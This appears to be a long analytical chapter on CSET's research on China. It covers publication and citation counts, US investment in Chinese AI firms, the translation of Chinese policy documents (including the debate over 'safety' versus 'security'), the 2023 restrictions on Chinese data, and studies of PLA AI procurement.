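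These categories become outdated, which limits their use for spotting new technology. CSET last redrew the clusters in 2025. Between updates, it adds new papers to existing clusters but doesn't create new clusters. Even when it redraws them, it leaves papers less than 1,000 days old out of the main calculation and attaches them afterwards. A topic less than about three years old therefore can't form its own cluster and will show up as growth inside an older one. Some clusters also have no clear theme, since researchers may cite each other because they are colleagues.

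### Who leads in AI research?

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, organizations in China contributed to 459,932 English-language AI articles from 2019 through 2024, or 25% of the world total. American organizations contributed to 261,681, or 14%, so China's raw count was 76% higher.

American articles were cited more on average, with 33.9 citations each against 22.3 for Chinese ones. Multiplying the number of articles by average citations gives about 10.3 million citations for China and 8.9 million for the United States, so China leads by only 16%. Which country leads among the most cited papers depends on the year, the cutoff and the version of the data.

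| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI articles in English | 2019–2024 | 14% | 25% |
| Most-cited 10% of articles | 2019–2024 | 24% | 33% |
| Most-cited 10%, earlier data | 2017–2022 | 36% | 31% |
| Most-cited 5% of articles | 2019 | About equal | About equal |
| Papers at 13 leading conferences | 2019 | 51% | 31% |

The earlier figures for the top 10% come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, which put the United States first. The later figures put China ahead. Chinese research did improve, but the two periods share four of their six years, so a real change could hardly explain a fall in the American share from 36% to 24%. CSET replaced its affiliation data and some of its sources between the two releases, which probably accounts for part of the drop. Treating the releases as a trend would therefore mix changes in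 research with changes in CSET's data.

The 2019 figures, from an earlier CSET comparison, could be read as a tie by citations or a clear American lead by conference papers. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* used a 10% cutoff and a different way of finding AI papers, and found that China passed the United States as early as 2016.

When a paper has authors in more than one country, CSET gives each country full credit. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac gives the example of an article with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo, which counts once for the United States and once for Japan. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which publishes a rival tracker, divides the credit by author, so the same article would count as two-thirds of a paper for the United States and one-third for Japan.

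In 2021, US-China collaborations made up 28% of America's highly cited AI papers and about 17% of China's. So for every 100 American papers, 28 were joint, and China had about 165 in total (28 / 0.17). If each country gets full credit for joint papers, China led by about 65%. If each gets half credit, the totals become 86 and 151, and China's lead grows to about 75%. Leaving out joint papers gives 72 and 137, a lead of about 90%. Full credit makes China's lead look smaller because the United States depended more on these collaborations, but it also reflects both countries' part in the work.

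Besides the rule on credit, ASPI and CSET had used different databases, ways of finding papers and pools for ranking citations. CSET tested the combined effect of these differences by repeating part of ASPI's analysis on its own data for 2018 to 2022. ASPI had found China ahead of the United States in highly cited machine learning papers and about level with it in language processing. CSET found the United States ahead in both.

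The measured size of the field can vary several-fold depending only on how it is defined. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) counted 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, while the Almanac's figures imply an average of about 300,000 a year. Both organizations reported that China leads in volume, which makes that finding more reliable than either total. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) republishes CSET's counts, so CSET's choices also reach people who have never heard of the center.

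Researchers can also inflate citation counts by citing their own papers, trading citations with colleagues, or favoring work from their own country. One check is to see where citations come from. CSET found that the top Chinese papers received 35% of their citations from outside China, and that this foreign attention had grown steadily. Domestic favoritism is hard to square with that pattern, though American papers still received more international citations. Another check is to count papers at leading conferences, since reviewers accept these before anyone can cite them, but deciding which conferences are leading requires judgment.

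CSET warns against using the Almanac alone to judge which country is "ahead". Companies and armed forces may never publish their most important work, and a paper is only an early step toward a product or a weapon. The lead also varies by subject. Chinese organizations contributed to 19% of articles on autonomous systems and American ones to 18%, while the United States led in medical uses of AI by 21% to 15%, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

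### American money in Chinese AI companies

Investment data have fewer records than publication data, and much more is missing from each one. In February 2023 Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of CSET published a study of American investors in Chinese AI companies. They used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, and looked at deals from 2015 through 2021. Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* reported the main figures:

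| | All investors | Deals with American participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals | 2,299 | 401 | 17% |
| Total value | $110 billion | $40.2 billion | 37% |

The 401 deals involved 167 American investors and 251 Chinese companies. Alper (2023), in *US investors have plowed billions into China's AI sector, report shows*, named the investment arms of Intel and Qualcomm among the investors. CSET revised the study two weeks later, after receiving new information from Qualcomm.

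The $40.2 billion includes money from other investors who joined Americans in funding rounds. Several investors usually share a round, and Crunchbase often gives only the total. If an American fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round, the figure includes the whole $100 million. Weinstein and Luong said they did not know how much had come from Americans. The figure is the most Americans could have contributed to the deals whose value Weinstein and Luong could see, and the true amount could be far lower.

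Undisclosed values cause a different error. Private companies often announce a deal without a price, so the deal is counted but adds nothing to the total value, which makes averages unreliable. The figures work out to about $100 million per deal with American participants and $37 million per deal without them. Americans may have joined larger rounds, or companies may have disclosed the price more often when Americans took part.

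The study gave some support to both sides of the policy debate. Chinese investors acting alone made 92% of the deals that had no American participant, which suggests that China's AI companies could raise most of their money at home. But 91% of the American deals were at the venture capital stage, when a company is young and needs more than cash. In KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, Weinstein said that an American backer's approval helps a startup attract other investors. This is plausible, but the study could not measure the value of mentoring or reputation because Crunchbase has no data on them.

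Other groups' figures are hard to reconcile with CSET's. CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) put the total at $40.29 billion for 2015 to 2023, from 243 American investors in 760 deals. That is almost the same total as CSET's, but from nearly twice as many deals over a longer period. CNAS and CSET must have defined either the deals or the money differently.

The Biden administration was already preparing restrictions when the study appeared, so CSET did not put the subject on the agenda. The study recommended a cautious approach in which the government would set clear goals and run a pilot program to collect data, because it could not yet monitor these investments well enough to regulate them. Toner recalled that CSET worked closely with the administration and asked whether officials had the information they would need to carry out the controls. In August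 2023 the White House issued an executive order on American investment in Chinese AI, quantum technology and semiconductors, and the Treasury began writing the rules. Even then, according to *Outbound Investment Controls* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), the key question was how much Chinese firms in these sectors needed American venture capital.

People in the policy debate continued to rely on the study after the order. *Statement for the Record* (Dezenski, 2024) cited it, and Luong testified in February 2024 before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. This doesn't show that the study changed the rules, which the administration might have written in much the same way without it.

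### The Observatory's tools and Project ATLAS

CSET publishes most of this data through the Observatory, where anyone can use it for free.

| Tool | What users can look up |
|---|---|
| Research Almanac | Output, growth and leading countries and organizations in more than 20 research topics |
| Country Activity Tracker | A country's AI papers, patents and investment |
| Map of Science | Research clusters, by subject, country and growth |
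| Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker | AI research by individual companies |
| Scout | English summaries of Chinese news and commentary on technology |
| Supply Chain Explorer | The steps and suppliers involved in making advanced chips |

CSET's workforce and data teams also built PATHWISE, the tool on AI and cyber talent. The Almanac and the Country Activity Tracker are good starting points for a quick comparison of countries, while the Map is better for finding a specialty whose name the user doesn't yet know.

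Outsiders can check only part of the work. CSET can't release the merged corpus because it contains commercially licensed data. It does publish its code and its labels for every paper in OpenAlex, which is free to download, and it updates the labels monthly. Readers can therefore look up whether CSET counted a given paper as AI, or recount the OpenAlex papers using a different definition. Recounting the whole corpus requires the licensed records, although CSET's move toward open sources is increasing the share that outsiders can check. The most recent two years are always incomplete because databases take time to add papers, so an apparent fall in output at the end of a chart is usually due to that delay.

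In 2026 the data team began Project ATLAS with support from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, whose research the Observatory tracks. The project uses language models to extract details from papers, describe fields of research and spot new fields earlier. It also covers patents, which CSET has sorted into about 116,000 clusters of their own, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the patent dataset.

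Patents could help address a limit of the publication data because they show where someone expects a discovery to have a commercial use. The corpus already records when a patent cites a paper, but an inventor may use research without citing it. On May 28, 2026, CSET brought together 16 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits to discuss other ways to link patents to research. It published their ideas that September in *Creating ATLAS*.

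## Translating Chinese government and military documents

CSET counts papers and investments to measure how much AI work goes on in China. Those counts can't show what the government wants from the work, so CSET's researchers also read Chinese documents. China's leaders run a huge bureaucracy through written plans, and they publish many of these plans so that provinces, companies and universities know what to do. An outsider can learn from a plan which technologies have priority, which ministry is responsible and when results are due. Other sources are harder to use. Tanner Greer, who directs a similar translation program, said in City Journal's *Parsing China* that foreigners can't enter most Chinese archives, officials no longer grant interviews and even visas are difficult to get.

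Few American officials could use these documents in 2019 because few read Chinese. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Introducing Scout*, there is also too much material even for professional China watchers, and most foreigners don't know where to look because many leading Chinese technology outlets are almost unknown abroad.

### From a Chinese website to an English PDF

CSET's analysts find some documents in their own reading, and outsiders can suggest others through a request form. Since September 2023 the Emerging Technology Observatory has also run Scout, which covers articles from 12 Chinese outlets and institutions, plus others that CSET analysts select from their reading. Scout's editors reject articles that only summarize foreign news, explain a technology in general terms or are too vague to teach an English-speaking reader much, according to the Observatory.

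When CSET chooses which documents to translate in full, it also decides which can wait. It published its translation of a set of Chinese requirements for generative AI five weeks after they were issued in February 2024. It took almost 19 months to publish translations of two draft standards from that April, according to the dates in CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025). China had finalized both standards by then, but CSET had not found a public copy of either final text, so the drafts were still the best evidence available.

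A contractor, Etcetera Language Group, translated these documents, and CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, edited them. According to his CSET biography, Murphy had spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency in roles including linguist, analyst and editor. To keep terms consistent, he maintains the public *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which has more than 15,000 entries. Its entries explain obscure programs and show when they were last revised. Murphy marks some translations as tentative, often because an organization or product has no official English name. The Chinese-language division of the American Translators Association lists the glossary as a reference.

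Murphy also adds notes where English would mislead. For example, in rules about training data, the word CSET translates as "foreign" literally means outside the borders of mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Key Chinese words appear in brackets after the English, which lets a reader of a standard tell *ying* (应, "shall"), which marks a requirement, from *yi* (宜, "should"), which marks a recommendation.

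CSET publishes its translations with the original title, issuing body and date, and links to the Chinese text and an archived copy. Readers can check the wording against the original even if the Chinese website later removes the document.

### What the collection contains

CSET's file numbers roughly indicate the collection's size. The February 2024 requirements are number 588, and a related standard that CSET was still translating in December 2025 is number 661. If the numbers run in order, the program took on nearly 600 documents in its first five years and only about 70 in the next two, though it may not have published them all. Most of the collection is Chinese, but it includes some Russian policy documents. The examples below come from CSET's *Reports* and other listings on its website.

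| Kind | Example | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| National plans | The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021–2025, and the industry plans that followed it | The leadership's priorities |
| Ministry plans and rules | The education ministry's 2018 plan for AI courses and talent | What universities or companies must do |
| Local military-civil fusion plans | One of the most detailed local plans CSET had found | How local officials steer technology toward the PLA's needs |
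| Defense industry documents | A defense regulator's list of emerging technologies | What interests the military |
| Budgets | The 2019 budgets of the police ministry and the main science foundation | How much money an agency has for its tasks |

CSET's researchers also read military journals, mainly as evidence for their own reports. Journal articles need to be read differently from ministry rules, because an officer writing about future wars is usually making an argument, while a ministry expects people to follow its rules.

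### One standard and one difficult word

In May 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft national standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public. CSET released an English translation that December, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

Under the draft, a company must assess each source of training data before collecting from it, then check the data it has collected. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" at either stage, the company may not use the source at all. Otherwise it may use the source but must filter out the forbidden material.

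Other rules cover the finished product. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer ordinary ones normally. The company must give users a convenient way to keep what they type out of future training, and must assess whether its supply of chips is secure. An appendix lists 31 types of risk. The first group is violations of "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power.

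The word *anquan* (安全), which appears in the title and throughout the text, is hard to translate because it can mean either "safety", which in English usually refers to accidents, or "security", which usually refers to deliberate attacks. The Chinese authors used "security" in the English title they supplied. CSET mostly used "safety", explaining in a note that the authors were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems.

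An American official preparing for talks with China could draw opposite conclusions depending on whether a translation uses "safety" or "security." "Safety requirements" might suggest that Beijing already makes companies guard against the dangers that worry Western AI safety researchers, which would give the two sides something to work on together. "Security requirements" sounds more like protecting networks and the state, and might make the official doubt that China means the same thing by AI risk. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* calls the document a "content security" standard, which points more directly to censorship.

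CSET's choice is reasonable but open to challenge, because the draft also deals with deliberate acts. Companies must watch for attacks on their models and threaten to suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. "Security" also has a political meaning in official Chinese usage, where state security refers to consolidating the Communist Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad (Hellström, *Security*). But using "security" everywhere would obscure the rules on accuracy and on protecting children. Some translators do so anyway, to avoid making a subjective choice each time. Chinese engineers have the same problem in their own language, and Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, proposed that they keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security.

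The content of the rules is better evidence of how seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risks than the choice of word in the title. An early version of the February 2024 requirements mentioned long-term risks such as deceptive AI and help with making biological weapons, but the draft national standard left them out.

CSET's introduction says the draft mainly aims to stop AI from producing content the Party finds objectionable. This corrects a naive reading of "safety", but the introduction's examples include hate speech and copyright infringement, which many democracies also restrict. CSET's summary of the February requirements is more careful, separating internationally recognized risks from those specific to Chinese censorship. These explanations can get lost when others reuse a translation. The Observatory's own database of AI laws says its copy of the February requirements may omit the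 translator's notes.

A dispute with larger stakes concerns *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* stated that China had announced in its 2017 national plan that it intended to build AGI. Yet Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan for 2026–2030 the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* cited an article arguing that "general-purpose" was the better translation of the older phrase.

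The first reading suggests that Beijing has been racing toward human-level machines since 2017, and the second that it wanted software with many uses. CSET also searched scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found a significant body of work on technologies that might lead to AGI. That is good evidence that some Chinese scientists are pursuing AGI, but it can't establish what the State Council meant in 2017.

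### How accurate translations can still mislead

Readers often mistake Chinese government plans for achievements. In 2006 the government replaced *jihua* with *guihua* in the name of its five-year plans, a move from prescription toward guidance, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan*. The English name stayed the same. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, warned that Beijing's enthusiasm for AI did not guarantee success. Binding rules may also have little effect. When CSET translated the final version of the generative AI standard, it doubted that China could enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies were competing so fiercely. Budgets and procurement notices are better evidence of what agencies do.

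A translator can also mislead by choosing the most alarming texts, even if every sentence is translated accurately. CSET helped limit this risk when it described a Chinese technology transfer plan, telling readers that the plan dealt only briefly with acquiring foreign technology and was mostly about moving inventions within China. CSET has also translated texts that reveal Chinese weaknesses, including a state newspaper's 2018 series on 35 technologies that China had to import.

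Military essays are especially easy to overinterpret. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a LessWrong contributor translated an article from the PLA's newspaper and introduced it by mentioning one author's military award and popular audio course. Those facts show that he is prominent, but not that the PLA has adopted his ideas. The Observatory similarly warns Scout's users not to infer China's overall priorities from the articles its editors select.

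Finally, some documents are never published, and others later disappear. By early 2024 China's science ministry still had not published its technology plan for 2021–2025, and the supreme court had cut the number of verdicts it released online by 63%, according to MERICS (2024), a German research institute on China. Archived copies help only if someone saved the document before it disappeared.

### The 2023 restrictions on Chinese data

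Foreign researchers lost access to much more Chinese data in 2023. In late March, CNKI, the database of Chinese journals that CSET had used to count papers, told institutions abroad that it would restrict their access. From April, the company database Qichacha required a Chinese phone number, and its rival Tianyancha could be reached only from an internet address in mainland China, as The China Project reported in *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Wind, a leading provider of financial data, also limited what overseas clients could see. In an essay for TIME, CSET researchers listed contracts, patents, dissertations, conference papers and statistics among the losses.

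In May 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tank research had helped prompt China's data restrictions. Adams's *China Tightens Its Grip on Data and Narrative* (2023) includes a CSET report on the Chinese military among the work that had alarmed officials. In *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, CSET acknowledged that the newspaper had named it and confirmed that its CNKI access had changed in March. CNAS noted in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that it had been named too.

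The link between US think tank reports and China's data restrictions depends on what Chinese officials told one newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, and there is another explanation. In September 2022 China began requiring security reviews of major data exports. CNKI was undergoing a review connected to those rules when it suspended part of its foreign service, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. The authorities were also pressuring foreign consultancies, including Bain and the Mintz Group, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*. A campaign this broad probably did not begin with a few think tank reports, but the reports may well have sped it up. Schneider and Zhang (2023) understood the Journal's account that way in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*.

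The researchers writing in TIME argued that the restrictions would backfire on China, because analysts with less evidence tend to assume the worst and people with one-sided views gain influence. The researchers had an obvious interest in regaining access, but their argument is plausible. It also implies that CSET's openness about its sources has a drawback, since Chinese officials can learn from each successful report which data foreigners find useful. The restrictions threatened the translation program less than the research on papers and companies. Beijing can close a database to foreigners and still serve its Chinese users, but it has to circulate a national plan widely if it wants people to carry it out.

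### Machine translation and other programs

By 2026 anyone could quickly translate a long Chinese document into English. The newsletter Sinocism, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to translate and format its bilingual version of *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. China also issues its own English versions of some top documents. It did so in October 2025 for the Party's proposal for the same plan, though Pekingnology's *In English* (2025) remarked that many people struggled to find them.

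CSET translated the proposal anyway, because Murphy thought the official English glossed over much of the nuance. Some phrases in CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* also appear in the plan that Claude translated, so readers can compare the translations. Where CSET has "great changes in the world unseen in a century", the Sinocism version has "century-long global transformation", which wrongly suggests that the changes last a hundred years. Claude translated another phrase as "new-and-old kinetic energy transition", which an official might take for energy policy. CSET's "new and old dynamic conversion" is hardly clearer, but a note explains that it means replacing or upgrading outdated industries. CSET also made a mistake in its introduction, which says the Party approved the proposal at its Fifth Plenum, while the translated title correctly says the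 Fourth.

Software has therefore made the English text easy to produce, but people still have to decide which documents matter and explain terms that a literal translation gets wrong. Scout already divides the work this way. A model drafts each summary, an editor checks it against the Chinese article, and a second editor reviews it before publication. The Observatory still advises users to cite the original article, because errors may remain.

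Several other institutions now do similar work:

- **DigiChina**, at Stanford, translates and discusses Chinese technology policy. It used "security" for *anquan* in *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019).
- **Interpret: China**, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had an archive of 200 translated speeches, papers and government documents by March 2023. Its model was the American effort to understand Soviet leaders during the Cold War, according to Moriyasu (2023), in *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears*.
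- **The Center for Strategic Translation**, which Greer directs, adds introductory essays and glossaries for readers with no background in Chinese politics, and has planned training seminars.
- **ChinAI**, a weekly newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, publishes informal translations of Chinese writing on AI.
- **The Irregular Warfare Center**, a US government body, supplies Chinese and Russian material on request. Its *Translations* page forbids recipients to post the texts online, so outsiders can't check them as easily as CSET's.

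## Measuring China's military AI and technology acquisition

Chinese plans describe what leaders want the military to have. To find out what it is buying, CSET's researchers read the PLA's published procurement notices. These include requests, which describe what a unit wants and invite offers, and awards, which name the winning company and often the price. Requests are evidence of demand and awards are evidence of purchases, but neither proves that a product arrived or worked.

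### One notice, from text to data point

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), CSET's first large study of this kind, covered eight months of 2020. The researchers collected 66,207 notices from the PLA and state-owned defense companies, of which 18,354 were public awards for equipment, including toilet seats and ball bearings. They searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "algorithm", "intelligent" and "unmanned", and got 523 matches. They read the matches and removed 180, including some in which "learning" meant military education. That left 343 AI-related contracts, or 1.9% of the equipment awards.

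Unit 63871 of the PLA's ground force awarded one of the 343 contracts in September 2020, for "research on key test technology for microwave reconnaissance jamming UAV" (a drone). The contract notice became a row of data roughly as follows:

| Field | Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The notice announces a winner | Contract award |
| Buyer | A five-digit unit code | Ground force, probably the Huayin munitions test base |
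| Supplier | Named in the notice | Xi'an Ruiweishen Electronic Technology |
| Value | Stated in the notice | About $160,000 |
| AI-related? | The Chinese word for "drone" contains "unmanned" | Yes |
| Application | "Jamming" | Information and electronic warfare |

The last two entries are judgment calls. The title doesn't mention AI, but the authors' rules counted complete drones as AI-related and excluded wing parts and molds. The contract could also have been classified under autonomous vehicles. Elsewhere in the study, they describe it as a contract to develop a jamming drone, although the title refers only to research on testing one. A test base might want that research for a Chinese weapon or for defense against a foreign one.

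The authors checked their sorting with Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Its application labels matched theirs in 50% of cases. One author then reviewed the disagreements, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, which raised agreement to 62%. Elicit had learned from the authors' labels, so the check was not independent, and the totals for each application are rough.

Autonomous vehicles were the largest group, with 121 contracts, followed by intelligence and surveillance with 63 and maintenance and logistics with 38. Information and electronic warfare had 29, or 8%. In their conclusion, the authors contradict this count by writing that a plurality of contracts concerned information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum.

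### From $49 million to $1.6 billion

Only 205 of the 343 contracts gave a price. Together they were worth $49 million, or about $240,000 each. Yet the figure that traveled furthest was an estimate that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Fedasiuk and his co-authors started with China's official defense budget, took the share that went to equipment in 2017, and multiplied by AI's share of public contracts:

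$209 billion × 41% × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

The estimate assumes that AI's share of the number of public contracts equals its share of all equipment spending, including secret programs. But a fighter jet and a software license each count as one contract. If the contracts without prices were as large on average as the others, all 343 would total about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year, which is a thirteenth of the estimate.

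The result also depends on whose contracts are counted. Many of the buyers were state-owned companies, and the space and missile manufacturer CASC placed 82 of the AI orders. AI made up 5% of contracts from the PLA's five service branches, which would put annual spending at about $4.3 billion.

Fedasiuk and colleagues called their $1.6 billion figure a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret or still in research. Public contracts probably miss a lot for that reason, but the true total could be below $1.6 billion, since AI purchases may be much smaller than the average equipment order. An earlier CSET study, using other sources, estimated that Chinese defense-related AI research cost at most $2.7 billion in 2018. Fedasiuk and colleagues' broader conclusion of "low billions" is a reasonable guess at the scale.

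The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* reported that China appeared to spend about as much on military AI as the United States. CSET's researchers had written that spending was "likely on par". Their American figures were $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Because the Chinese contracts include drones, the fairer comparison is with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which is mostly above the Chinese range.

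### Who wins the contracts

The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined suppliers to assess whether military-civil fusion was working. The researchers gathered 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They searched using Chinese keywords, then classified each notice separately with a second keyword test and a small OpenAI model. If the two results disagreed, a person decided.

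These rules were much broader than those of 2021. They covered hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, and the second keyword list included "data", "server" and "experiment". The definitions and the mix of buyers both changed between the studies, so their totals are not a reliable measure of growth. The first study found 343 contracts in eight months, and the second found 1,249 between May and December 2024. Better evidence of growth comes from the newer dataset, in which awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is an increase of 20%, although the study gives it as 16%.

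In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The authors investigated the 338 that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts toward their parent organizations' totals.

| Supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
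| "Nontraditional vendors" | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The study found that nontraditional vendors, defined as companies that report no state ownership, won 48% of these contracts but only 26% of the known value. State-owned firms took 63% of the value. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won the most contracts, 92, just ahead of CETC, a state-owned electronics group, with 90. Of the top 15 suppliers, 11 were state firms or research institutions with defense ties.

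Some "nontraditional" vendors are also close to the state. iFlytek Digital, the one with the most contracts, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech recognition company whose technology the government used for surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek executives were among the new owners. Another vendor, Sichuan Tengden, makes a combat drone that the PLA's missile force has flown near Japan and Taiwan. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded the company, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. The authors acknowledged that many such firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

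They also compared success rates and found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, against 63% for state firms. The authors took this as evidence against the idea that state firms face little competition. This evidence is weak. Each notice names at most three bidders, so many losing bids are missing, as the authors noted. They also calculated the rates only for organizations that had won at least twice. This leaves out, for example, a small company that bid ten times and won once, and such omissions probably raise the rate for small private firms the most.

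The two studies agree that the PLA buys AI from many young private companies. In the 2020 data, 166 of 273 suppliers were private, and about two-thirds of those were founded in 2010 or later. In the newer data, two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were also founded in 2010 or later. This pattern is hard to attribute to government policy, because China's whole technology industry was booming in those years. McFaul and colleagues said it was unclear whether military-civil fusion was responsible.

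The findings on civilian research partners are the most useful to Western universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts. East China Normal University, rated "low risk" in ASPI's register of Chinese defense universities, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. Publishing such names carries legal risk, as CSET learned from threats over a biotechnology report.

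### What the PLA asks for

In 2026 CSET moved from studying awards to studying requests, which usually contain more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. The paper, the first in a series, covered command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

Some requests were very specific. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio and images in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, with a tool for replacing faces in videos. One request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA made many requests for ways to detect submarines, an area where the United States has long had an advantage. It also wanted software to help commanders make decisions. The authors argued that this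 was partly because it lacks confidence in its officers.

Most requests had small budgets and many had deadlines three to six months away, so the PLA appears to be trying out many ideas cheaply. However, many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

Outsiders can check less of this work than of *Harnessed Lightning*, for which CSET posted the raw contract data publicly on GitHub. Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual requests, because the documents were sensitive and no longer online, but invited readers to contact them with questions. They also declined to count requests by purpose, since many were vague or had several purposes. This was probably wise, but readers must therefore trust the researchers' sense of what was common.

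In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* described dozens of similar procurement documents from the previous six months, all for tools based on DeepSeek's models. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reviewed notices and patents itself and found that PLA-affiliated organizations wanted and used Huawei chips, but it could not verify every tender that Jamestown had seen.

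### From buying to fighting

About a quarter of the notices in the 2020 collection were marked confidential or secret, and the most sensitive programs may never appear on a procurement site. In September 2025, China paraded underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, but CSET's researchers found no requests for major weapons systems among their 9,000 documents. Public notices are therefore better evidence about software, components and experiments than about the weapons that would matter most in a war. They may also mislead about priorities. Only 4% of the AI contracts in 2020 concerned command and control, a subject Chinese strategists write about frequently, and CSET's researchers suspected that the important projects were secret.

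A procurement request can also be a sign of weakness. If a navy asks for help in recognizing submarines from sonar recordings, it wants that ability and probably doesn't yet have it to the standard it needs. The same document can therefore be read as evidence of Chinese ambition or of a Chinese shortcoming. A contract award shows only that the buyer chose a supplier to attempt the work. The number of vendors is also ambiguous, since 243 small suppliers might give the PLA many good ideas or leave it with products that can't exchange data.

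For CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published in 2024, Sam Bresnick, who later co-wrote the procurement studies, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Many of the Chinese defense experts who wrote them thought their armed forces were poorly prepared to use AI. They described shortages of good military data, weak sensors and communications networks, inadequate testing, and systems that an enemy could hack or deceive. Some of these problems arise because China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data from which an AI system could learn. One result, which Fedasiuk and colleagues had noticed earlier, was that the PLA struggled to get the radar signatures it needed to train target recognition systems.

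This evidence is biased in the opposite direction from the promises of companies seeking contracts, because engineers who want research money have a reason to emphasize unsolved problems. Journal articles also age quickly in this field, and many of these were published before the PLA could download a capable language model for free. Still, the writers had little to gain from telling foreigners that the PLA was weak, and they identified problems that buying more software won't fix. The notices show that the PLA is trying many uses of AI and spending modestly, but not whether its AI would work against an enemy trying to defeat it.

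### Hannas on foreign technology and general AI

Procurement records cover what the PLA buys inside China. William Hannas, a former CIA analyst on CSET's founding team, studies how China gets technology from abroad. In a 2019 CSET report, he and Huey-Meei Chang divided the channels into legal (such as joint ventures and study abroad), illegal (such as theft and hacking) and "extralegal". Extralegal channels, such as programs that pay scientists overseas to do some of their work in China, may not break any law but escape official scrutiny. The evidence came largely from Chinese policy documents and from descriptions the organizations involved gave of their own work. In 2021 Hannas and the journalist Didi Kirsten Tatlow edited a book on the subject, *China's Quest for Foreign Technology: Beyond Espionage*.

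CASC, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, may have obtained foreign equipment through one of the 2020 contracts. It ordered intelligent sensor equipment from Zhongtian Yonghua, a Beijing company that was listed in a business directory as a distributor of American and Japanese instruments. The supplier was on no American sanctions list. The directory entry doesn't prove that the equipment in this order was foreign.

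A catalog of channels shows how technology could reach China, but it doesn't show how much did or how much it helped. Most of the people who use these channels are doing ordinary science or business. Critics of American policy, including many academics and civil rights groups, have argued that suspicion of such ties harmed innocent researchers. Their main target was the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. In one case, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over alleged undisclosed links to China, then dropped the charges a year later. These critics objected to the prosecutions, not to Hannas's research in particular. His findings can even support part of their case, because if most transfer is legal, criminal law is a poor tool for stopping it.

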